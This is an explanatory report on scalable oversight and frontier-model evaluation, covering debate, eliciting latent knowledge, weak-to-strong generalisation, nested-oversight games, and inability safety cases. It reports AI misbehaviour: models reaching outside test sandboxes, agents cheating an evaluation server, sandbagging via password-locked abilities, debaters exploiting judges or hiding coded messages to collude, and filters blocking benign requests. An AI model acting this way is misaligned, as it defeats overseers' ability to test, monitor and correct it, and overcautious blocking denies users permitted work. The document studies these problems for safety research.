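Schut and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But that standard error seems too small. With eight gains, two losses and a total gain of 11 puzzles, it can't be much below 0.3 however the gains were distributed. The average is then at most about 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is still fairly good evidence of improvement. A cruder test that only counts gains and losses gives weaker evidence, because a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen by chance about 11% of the time.

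Even if the improvement is real, the grandmasters may not have learned the particular concepts. Studying AlphaZero's answers could instead have taught them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they suspect it matters less for players who routinely look for unusual ideas. A second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would have helped settle the question, and the student networks did have such a comparison. The puzzles before and after study were also different, and with only four per concept, one easy puzzle could noticeably change the result.

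Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. It gives reasonable evidence that top players can learn something from ideas extracted this way, but much weaker evidence that any particular vector represents a concept people lacked. Other researchers can examine the experiment's puzzles, but they can't repeat the extraction because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary.

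The method also depended on a trustworthy ranking of good and bad sequences, which many evaluators don't have. AlphaZero's search supplied the ranking, and finished games had already shown that AlphaZero played better than people. Without such a ranking, researchers wouldn't know which activations to contrast. The method looked for only one concept per plan, and only for concepts that a weighted sum of activations can represent.

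### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught by example partly because they couldn't adequately describe the concepts in words. They thought the concept behind the bishop move used tactical threats to reach long-term goals, but warned that this description might not capture its depth. Its connections to known concepts, such as gaining space, didn't define it either. They observe that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept resemble old ones, because the words already refer to those, so a truly new concept may need a new word.

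Been Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero study, developed this argument with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They think people and machines divide up the world differently, so existing words will often fit a machine's concepts badly and lead people to read their own ideas into the machine. They propose inventing words for concepts people want to teach machines and for machine concepts people need to learn. A good word would be general enough to reuse in many situations but specific enough to convey precise information.

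In their demonstration, they added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained the model to associate it with answers of a certain length. Another word stood for greater variety among answers. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues extended the method to concepts such as flattery and deliberately incorrect answers. They trained only the numbers that represent the new word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. A user could then put the word in a prompt to get the behaviour.

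They also asked models to explain the new words in ordinary language. They tested each explanation by putting it in the prompt in place of the word and seeing whether it produced the same behaviour. This test is useful because it doesn't depend on the explanation sounding plausible. Sometimes a model offered a familiar word that affected its behaviour in the same way as the new word, even though a human reader would see no connection between the two.

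These experiments mostly started from concepts people already had, such as short answers and flattery, so people could easily collect examples and recognise success. The results show that a new word can give people control over a model's behaviour. They are much weaker evidence that a word can teach people a concept they never had. Evaluators would need such a concept to recognise an unfamiliar ability. The grandmasters came closer to learning one, and they did so without words.

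Some features may be impossible to name. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues investigated why changes to an image that are too small for people to see can make a network mistake a dog for a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they changed images in this way and labelled each one with the network's mistaken answer, so a picture that anyone would call a dog was labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary ones. It classified the ordinary images correctly far more often than chance.

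The new network could only have learned this from the tiny changes, so they must have contained patterns that help distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary images. These patterns are useful for prediction, even though a network's sensitivity to invisible changes is still a defect for anyone who needs the network to be hard to fool. Before this experiment, it was natural to regard that sensitivity as only a defect.

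Researchers could name one of these patterns, but nobody could point to it in a photograph. The ophthalmologists who learned to judge sex from retinal images could see the relevant features once someone had shown them where to look, but these patterns may have no features that a person could learn to see.

A word can still be useful if people need an instrument to tell where it applies. People can't see ultraviolet light, but they can measure it, predict its effects on skin and talk about it sensibly. An evaluator could likewise use a detector to find an imperceptible pattern and check whether a model's answers change when the pattern is removed. This works once someone has isolated the pattern, but the evaluator has to trust the detector because no one can check its readings by eye.

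## What this means for overseeing models stronger than their overseers

During training, a wrong mark changes the model itself rather than just misleading people about it, as it would on a test. Developers train language models partly by having people or other models judge their replies, then adjusting the model to produce more of what the judges prefer. If the judge, like the one with the twenty solutions, reads only final answers, training does not reward the model for checking its reasoning, however many replies the judge marks.

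The model may still learn to recognise flawed reasoning, since it has read plenty of mathematics. But the judge can't reward it for using or reporting what it has learned. Scalable oversight refers to methods that would let people or weaker models supervise models more capable than themselves. Any such method must give the overseer a new way to draw the distinction it lacks, borrow that distinction from another model, or assume that the model in training will supply it.

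### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, uses what a camera shows now to predict what it would show after a possible sequence of actions. The system then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would rate most highly. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. People would approve because the video would look perfect.

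To predict that video, the predictor must somehow represent what is in front of the camera. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly about scenes where they can't be sure.

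Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator puts what the predictor has represented into human terms. The human simulator outputs what a person would believe after watching the video. The two agree in simple scenes, where people's beliefs are correct. When the thief leaves a picture, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

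Suppose people label 10,000 training scenes and get every one right. The direct translator and the human simulator both match all 10,000 labels, so training on them can't favour either reporter. If fakes fooled the labellers in 20 scenes, the direct translator would disagree with 20 labels and the human simulator with none, so training would favour the reporter that repeats people's mistakes. The doctors' cancer labels would have the same effect on a model that could see tumours the doctors missed.

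A probe trained on the same labels has the same weakness, because a feature that tracks whether a person would think the diamond is there fits those labels at least as well as a feature that tracks whether it is actually there.

### Better labels for the reporter

Christiano and colleagues then look for labels that would distinguish the two reporters. One idea is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and label the scenes afterwards. Like the two-ball test, this gives the overseers a new distinction, because the operator remembers what happened. A reporter that simulates the watchers will get some of these labels wrong.

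But a reporter could instead simulate a more careful person. If a human operator could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, this reporter would check for all of them, and its answers would match every label. It would still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody knows, because it checks only for tricks that people can invent.

Another idea is to have AI assistants teach human overseers more about the world, including distinctions they don't yet make, so that they can label harder scenes. Even if the assistants are honest, training a model to explain may take far more computation than training it to predict. Christiano and colleagues compare a network that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If the second takes much more computation to train, people will be unable to keep up with the predictor using any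 realistic amount of computation.

A third idea is to search for the model of the world that would let people make the best predictions, and have them adopt it. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "thief", in which case people couldn't use it to say whether the diamond was safe. This is a worse form of the vocabulary problem from chess, because people would also lose the words they already had.

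All these objections describe worst cases. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if they can describe one plausible situation where it fails, because they want methods that would still work for models far beyond human ability. Their argument therefore shows that the strategies they consider aren't guaranteed to work. It provides little evidence about how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator, and they find it plausible at first sight that a network would more naturally learn to translate directly.

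The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that doesn't depend on better labels. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, so researchers could train another network to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's activations, and distrust the reporter if this is easy to do. But an honest reporter would also need some of this knowledge, because it has to answer in terms that people use.

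### How a debate narrows a dispute

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose training two models to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Each model answers a question, then the two take turns making short statements up to a limit. The game is zero-sum, and the judge picks the winner. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

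Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a judge should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the judge had stopped listening after Alice's objection, they would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason, because they didn't know to ask about an express service.

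The method is easier to analyse in mathematics, and Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. There are 18 primes from 1 to 64, but suppose Alice says there are 19 because she counts 57 as prime. The judge doesn't have time to check all 64 numbers. Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left.

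| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 57–60 |
| 57–60 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 57–58 |
| 57–58 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 57 |

The judge checks that Alice's counts add up at each stage, then divides 57 by 3 and gets 19, so Alice loses. Because her total was wrong, her count for at least one half had to be wrong at every stage. If she had told the truth, Bob would have had no wrong count to challenge, and the dispute would have ended at a number she had classified correctly. A range of about a billion numbers would need only 30 rounds.

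The judge can use Bob's ability to find the error without having to trust him, because the judge only needs to add, subtract and test one number. The debate replaces a question the judge can't answer with one the judge can, though the judge still can't count primes quickly.

Irving and colleagues compare this with classes of problems in computer science. Let H be a fast procedure that plays the part of the judge, and let q be the question. A judge with no help can settle questions in the class P, those that H can answer directly. With one adviser, the judge can settle questions in NP, for which some piece of evidence x makes H(q, x) accept. The two factors of 2⁵⁹ − 1, which prove that it isn't prime, are evidence of this kind. A debate adds an opponent who can answer each statement, so the judge accepts if

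there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) accepts.

If the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, a fast judge can settle every question in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would take an astronomically long time. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

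The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real models to solve all of PSPACE. Like the interactive proof about shuffled graphs, the result shows that a weak judge need not be the limiting factor under the right rules.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Two agents could see the whole image and chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could choose misleading pixels, but they couldn't invent any. Debate needs evidence of this kind, and Irving and colleagues point out that debating a coin toss would be useless if nobody ever revealed the coin.

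### Errors that neither side can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on debates between people about physics questions with surprising answers. Many of the questions came from the book *Thinking Physics* (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023). The debates exposed a weakness that researchers now call the obfuscated-arguments problem. A debater on the wrong side could build a long, complicated argument that the other debater had no short way to rebut (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024).

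In the dispute about primes, Bob can count the primes in each half, so he always knows which half to challenge. Suppose instead that Alice offers an argument with 128 steps, one of which is false. Bob knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't tell which step is false. He has to guess a half in each of seven rounds, so his chance of reaching the false step is 1 in 128, and the judge will nearly always decide for Alice. Distrusting every long argument wouldn't help much, because the judge would then reject the correct ones too.

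*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes different rules. Alice, the prover, still divides her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each claim is true. Alice then chooses one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

Bob no longer needs to find the false step. He can say that each of the 128 steps is 99% likely, which gives the whole argument only a 28% chance of being right if the steps are independent (0.99¹²⁸). To win, Alice has to show that a particular estimate is too high or too low. If she doesn't know where the flaw is either, she has no good way to choose which estimate to challenge.

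The new rules can make it harder for an honest Alice to win. If Bob had said 99.9% for each step, the argument's chance of being right would have been 88%, so a tiny disagreement about each step makes a large difference to the conclusion. An honest prover's ability to win depends on an assumption called stability, which roughly means that small changes like this don't matter much. Without stability, an honest estimator can still defeat any incorrect argument, according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, so the protocol may reject some good answers but should not accept bad ones. When the assumption holds, an honest debater needs only about as much computing power as a dishonest opponent, according to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

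Prover-estimator debate still relies on the debaters to draw distinctions, and it needs at least one of them to be trying to win honestly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* adds that even honest debaters can disclose information through the transcript that they shouldn't. A judge might not notice because, according to Mahran, a sender can hide a message by choosing between replies that look the same to the reader. If the sender only ever swaps such replies, the reader cannot detect the code. Two debaters could in principle use such a code to cooperate against the judge.

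### Debates in front of weak judges

In many earlier experiments, the debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't read. Debate often helped, but part of the benefit may have come from the judge seeing some of the text through the quotes. Debate helped less reliably when the judge could see everything. Three experiments from 2026 test this harder case, in which the judge has the information but lacks ability.

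Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. For comparison, the strong model argued for its solution without a critic. The judge was scored by F1, which for correct solutions combines the share the judge identifies with how often it is right when it calls a solution correct. This score was averaged with the equivalent score for incorrect solutions.

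Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, although a simpler prompt raised it by only 7 points for one of those three. It made no clear difference for the other two pairs. In one of the pairs that improved, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles unaided, while the model it judged, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could solve 62.5%. Most of the improvement in these three pairs came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

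Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when both the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the first condition makes sense, because the judge can't learn a distinction from the critic that the critic doesn't make.

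Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, and a single critique gave nearly all the benefit. This fits poorly with the theory of debate, in which the benefit comes from repeatedly narrowing the dispute. The experiment supports giving a weak judge a capable critic, but provides little evidence that a long debate helps the judge more.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people as well as models. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. When participants instead questioned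 a single model arguing for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement is less impressive than it sounds. The percentages fit 38 correct choices out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it, and 53 is only about 1.5 standard errors above the number expected from guessing. Some people who guessed at first may also have guessed again, which would have moved a low starting score back towards 50% even if the debate didn't help. Combining several people's answers and giving more weight to confident ones did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

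Debate affected model judges differently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 in advance what to believe about a topic, debate tended to strengthen that belief. Its accuracy rose slightly if the belief was true and fell if it was false.

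Shared mistakes were a problem for panels of judges, as they are for graders. When seven-judge panels included five different models, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, but it did not improve the accuracy of panels made up of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In the panels of copies, outvoted judges changed their answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

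*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests an alternative to debate in which the two stronger models advising the judge try to resolve their disagreement step by step before the judge decides. With the one pair of advisers tested, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average compared with debate, but worsened two stronger judges' results by 3.7% and 2.8%. A weak judge may well find an agreed account easier to follow, but if both advisers make the same mistake, they have no disagreement to resolve and the judge gets no warning.

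Debate training also rewards debaters for winning, which can teach them to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026. Wells and colleagues found that debaters trained with a weaker model as judge got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues reported that debate training led to less exploitation than ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. Debate may therefore be better than the usual method even if it doesn't eliminate exploitation.

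### Students that outperform their teachers

Weak-to-strong generalisation leaves the overseer as it is and relies on the stronger model to make up for the overseer's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced an experiment to test this. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes it, researchers train a small model on correct answers, and this becomes the weak supervisor. They train a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels. Finally they train a copy of the larger model on the correct answers to find its ceiling. The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

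PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

Suppose the supervisor gets 70% of questions right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling is 90%. The student has recovered a quarter of the gap, (75 − 70) / (90 − 70), so its PGR is 0.25. A student that only matched its supervisor would have a PGR of 0, and one that did worse would have a negative PGR.

A student model can become more accurate than the supervisor whose answers it learns from. Goel and colleagues ask how a model with 60% accuracy could reach 75% after training on labels that are only 70% accurate. They attribute such gains to complementary knowledge, meaning that the student already knows things the supervisor doesn't. The student learns what the task is from the labels, and its own knowledge helps with cases the supervisor gets wrong.

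If a supervisor's mistakes follow no pattern, the student can't easily learn a rule for them and is more likely to learn the rule behind the correct labels. But a capable student whose supervisor labels every convincing fake diamond as real can learn to do the same and become a human simulator. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* examined how far students imitate their supervisors' errors.

One remedy in that paper rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they conflicted with the supervisor's labels. This improved results on most of the 22 language tasks. But it works only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor, and it could make the student's mistakes harder to correct. Students in the 2023 experiments often outperformed their supervisors, but as Mahran notes, a substantial gap remained.

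A later experiment seemed to close this gap. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised one with four billion. Two people spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

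Computing PGR requires the correct answers. The Claude agents could submit a method to an evaluation server, see its score, and try again, so they could find methods that work on a particular set of questions. An overseer of a model that surpassed all human experts would have no such server for the questions that matter most. Anthropic presents the result as evidence about problems whose outcomes a program can score. It reports that the agents also found unexpected ways to cheat, and it considers designing good evaluations the main obstacle to further progress.

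The gain may not carry over to larger systems either. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results vanished in production. Even if a PGR of 0.97 held everywhere, the overseer would be no better at recognising a good answer. Weak-to-strong generalisation assumes that the student already makes the distinction the overseer misses, and that training on the overseer's labels will bring it out. Researchers can test this assumption where they know the answers but have to extrapolate elsewhere.

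### How oversight changes as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly oversight gets harder as the gap in ability widens. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or expose a usually stronger opponent. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a killer among them. In Debate, a judge tries to pick the true side. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for hidden malicious behaviour in a program, and in Wargames it tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping its developer's control.

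The researchers gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. As a rough measure of general ability, they used the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model could play at all, then rise with general ability, and level off once the model had mastered the game. Skill at a simple counting game followed this pattern fairly well.

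In Debate, stronger models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters, which is encouraging for oversight. In Backdoor Code, general ability improved the attackers more than the overseers, which is more worrying. The main reason was that stronger attackers more often produced backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker attackers.

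Engels and colleagues then considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so their chances of success multiply. Suppose overseers have a 400-point advantage in a game against opponents of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in the game for either side. Overseeing a model 400 points stronger in a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three steps, the overall chance drops to about 56%, because the extra step adds more risk of failure than the smaller gaps remove.

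The table gives the estimated chance of success when the final model is 400 Chatbot Arena points stronger than the first overseer, with the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These figures come from curves fitted to the games, not from observed chains of overseers. Debate looks much safer than the other games only because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so its estimate of 51.7% is hardly better than guessing. The games are also simple, and the opponents behaved deceptively because they were instructed to. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person.

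Chatbot Arena ratings, the measure of general ability, depend on which replies people prefer, so they may miss skills that voters can't recognise. Two models 400 points apart could be much further apart in writing code or in planning. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may partly reflect human preferences instead of intelligence.

In nested oversight, overseers get each new distinction from the model one step below the one they are checking. This is safe only if they know that the lower model is trustworthy, and their evidence is that it passed an earlier check. If that check was too coarse, an untrustworthy model could pass it and then judge its successors. In the games, the researchers knew who the killer was and which programs contained a backdoor, so they could count such failures. In a real chain, there might be nobody above the first step who could tell that one had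 happened.

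## What this means for audits and safety cases of frontier models

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For an AI model, the simplest kind is an inability argument, the claim that the model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability. If that is true, nobody needs to know how honest the model is or how well its safeguards work. But the main evidence for it is usually that the model failed a series of tests.

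### What an inability argument assumes

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers usually build such an argument. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, and try to get the model to succeed at those tasks. If it does, the developer adds safeguards or delays the release. If it doesn't, the developer concludes that the model probably lacks the dangerous ability.

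That conclusion holds only if the evaluators have thought of every route to harm that matters, and if a model can't do the dangerous task without being able to do the proxy task. A model that fails to break into a server by finding a software flaw, for example, might still get in by persuading an employee to reveal a password. The evaluators must also have got close to the model's best performance.

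Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to defend these assumptions for human misuse, where evaluators can give themselves advantages over attackers, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. In their other paper, they point out that evaluators lose these advantages if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define it.

For a model acting on its own, evaluators need to measure the best the model could do, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to show that an evaluation has done so. A model might narrowly fail every part of a dangerous task during testing, then learn what it was missing from information it comes across while doing the real task.

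Developers use tests to decide whether it is safe to train the next model. They look for precursors, which are simpler abilities they expect to see before the dangerous one. Suppose evaluators run their tests each time the training compute doubles, but the dangerous ability needs only 50% more compute than its precursor. A model could then gain both between two tests. The two could also appear together if both depend on something else the model has just learned.

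Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish these assumptions and defend them to outside experts, and to halt development if the defence isn't good enough. They think nobody can currently defend the assumptions about autonomous models, so their proposal would rule out inability arguments for those models. A developer could reply that it doesn't need the assumptions if it treats the model as capable and relies on safeguards instead.

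Some developers now state at least some of their assumptions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes the numbered claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its "threat modeling is sufficient". It lists as a limitation that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. This lets critics challenge a specific premise. The report has about nine pages on covert capabilities and two on whether Anthropic has thought of the right threats, though the claim about threat modeling is harder to check.

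### How much a failed test should reassure

The value of a negative result depends on the test's detection rate, meaning the share of models with the ability that the test would catch. Let p be the probability that a model has the ability before the test, and s the detection rate. If a model without the ability never passes, the probability that a model has it after failing is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

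| Detection rate | Chance that the model has the ability, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 9.1% | 28.6% |
| 30% | 14.9% | 41.2% |

If a test detects an ability in only 30% of the models that have it, a negative result barely lowers the estimated probability that a model has the ability. The same result is less reassuring for a stronger model, because evaluators have more reason to expect the ability before testing.

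The three assumptions behind an inability argument all affect the detection rate. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the evaluators have thought of the relevant route to harm, a 90% chance that their proxy captures it, and a 70% chance that they get the model to show what it can do. If these chances multiply, the detection rate is about 50%, and a model with a 20% chance of being dangerous before the evaluation still has an 11% chance after passing it.

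If a model is thought to have a 20% chance of having an ability, negative results from five independent tests, each with a detection rate of 30%, would reduce that chance to 4%. If all five tests miss the same models, the chance would fall only to 14.9%, the same as after one test.

A blind spot that evaluators don't know about makes them overestimate their detection rate, and the test results won't reveal the error. Suppose they start with a 20% chance that a model has an ability and believe their tests would detect it 90% of the time. If the tests find nothing, they will report a 2.4% chance that the model has the ability. But if 30% of capable models have it in a form that none of the tests can detect, the true detection rate is 63% and the remaining chance is 8.5%. Even perfect tests for the forms they know about would leave a 7% chance.

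The values of p and s are rough guesses, so the second digit of any of these figures is unreliable. Writing them down is still useful, because a developer who claims that a failed test is reassuring then has to state how often the test would have succeeded if the model had the ability.

### Verdicts on Claude and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose skills limit the development of new weapons. A developer explains its decisions about whether a model has reached thresholds like these in a system card, which it publishes with the model.

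Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, places the model at CB-1 but not CB-2, a judgement the company holds "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same judgement. In summarising its reasons, Anthropic mostly compares the two models. It says Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and hadn't improved on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying.

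Comparing a model with its predecessor is reasonable once, but a series of such comparisons can miss a large cumulative gain. Suppose the CB-2 threshold lies 10 points above Mythos 5.1 on some scale, and evaluators regard any gain below 3 points as modest. Five releases that each gain 2 points would reach the threshold, though each gain would look modest. The model's persistent weaknesses are better evidence than these comparisons because they give a reason why it can't replace an expert. But they might matter less when a user can supply the judgement the model lacks.

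*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the more detailed evidence in the card for Mythos 5.2, released in November. People used the model to work on two scenarios, one involving rare earths and the other bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was and which technical details mattered.

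By one measure, the value of the model's help had nearly doubled since September, but feasibility was still low. The verdict depended on how much weight experts gave each of these. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but wants Anthropic to say what result would have crossed the threshold. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether a model missed it narrowly or by a lot.

Expert feasibility scores also have the weakness that Si and colleagues found in research proposals, where reviewers changed their minds about ideas after someone carried them out. Nobody can safely test a plan for a new weapon by trying to make it, but evaluators could carry out some of the harmless plans that participants produce and check how well the feasibility scores predicted the results.

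Thezvi objects more strongly to Anthropic's verdict on automated AI research. In September, Anthropic said its measures did not show AI doubling the pace of its development for a sustained period. METR later estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate concerned a newer internal model, though thezvi considers the two models close in ability. The plausible range includes the doubling threshold, so the verdict depends heavily on who has the burden of proof.

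Cybersecurity offers more direct evidence, because a program can usually confirm that an attack works. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 missed only about 190, so this benchmark is nearing its ceiling.

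It also covers only flaws that people already know about. Anthropic says a security firm found that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 discovered. Even unanimous agreement among those other models would have been poor evidence that the software was clean. Anthropic had reported "no indication" that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities. The value of that finding depends on how likely the tests were to reveal such an ability if the model had it.

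OpenAI took another approach to uncertainty with GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, and in September it classified the model as Critical. Saying that a capability cannot be ruled out is much easier to defend than saying the model lacks it, because it requires no upper bound on the model's ability. A developer that adds safeguards at that point no longer depends on arguing that the model lacks the capability.

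Cautious safeguards can also block harmless work. Anthropic acknowledged that its filters for Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, would stop some benign requests. It later reported about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 and said the new safeguards were just as robust. If they were, many of the earlier blocks had done little for safety.

### Locking an ability to see whether testers find it

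Evaluators can estimate their detection rate by testing models whose abilities they already know. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* (Krasheninnikov, 2024) describes password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. If evaluators without the password conclude that the ability is missing, someone who knows the password can count that as a miss.

Mahran reviews several experiments of this kind. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless they saw a password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) also used circuit breaking, training that disrupts the internal activity behind an ability. Better prompts recovered the abilities of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions. But in a code-generation task, only fine-tuning worked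 on the circuit-broken model. Evaluators who had tried only prompts would have concluded that it couldn't write the code.

These results are a good reason to include fine-tuning in an audit, but they probably overstate how capable auditors are. Someone has to provide the demonstrations, which is impossible for an ability that no person has. A trained lock may also be unusually easy to remove. Mahran suggests that a few demonstrations suffice because only a small part of the model's weights carries the lock, and a real obstacle to good performance might be more deeply embedded.

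Small trials also leave the detection rate very uncertain. If evaluators recover nine of ten locked abilities, their true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 56%. At that rate, if the model had a 20% chance of having an ability before testing, a test that found nothing would still leave a 10% chance, about four times the chance left at a 90% detection rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is above 90%, evaluators would have to recover about 29 abilities in a row.

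Fine-tuning can also fail to expose a model that underperforms on only some tasks. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model holds back on only one of the ten, that task has an even chance of being in the test set, and training on the five training tasks may never correct the behaviour.

Redwood Research suggests looking for signs that a model is unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. For example, the model may be unable to think of this strategy, its scores may follow the trend set by earlier models, or it may do better on easy tasks than on hard ones, as expected. These signs are most useful for familiar abilities. Nobody knows how good a model should be at something no earlier model has tried, so evaluators wouldn't notice if its score was too low.

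It has also become harder to argue that models can't think of the strategy. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. It also reached outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The drop may mean that its behaviour has improved, or that it more often realises when someone is watching. Anthropic says the suspicion makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

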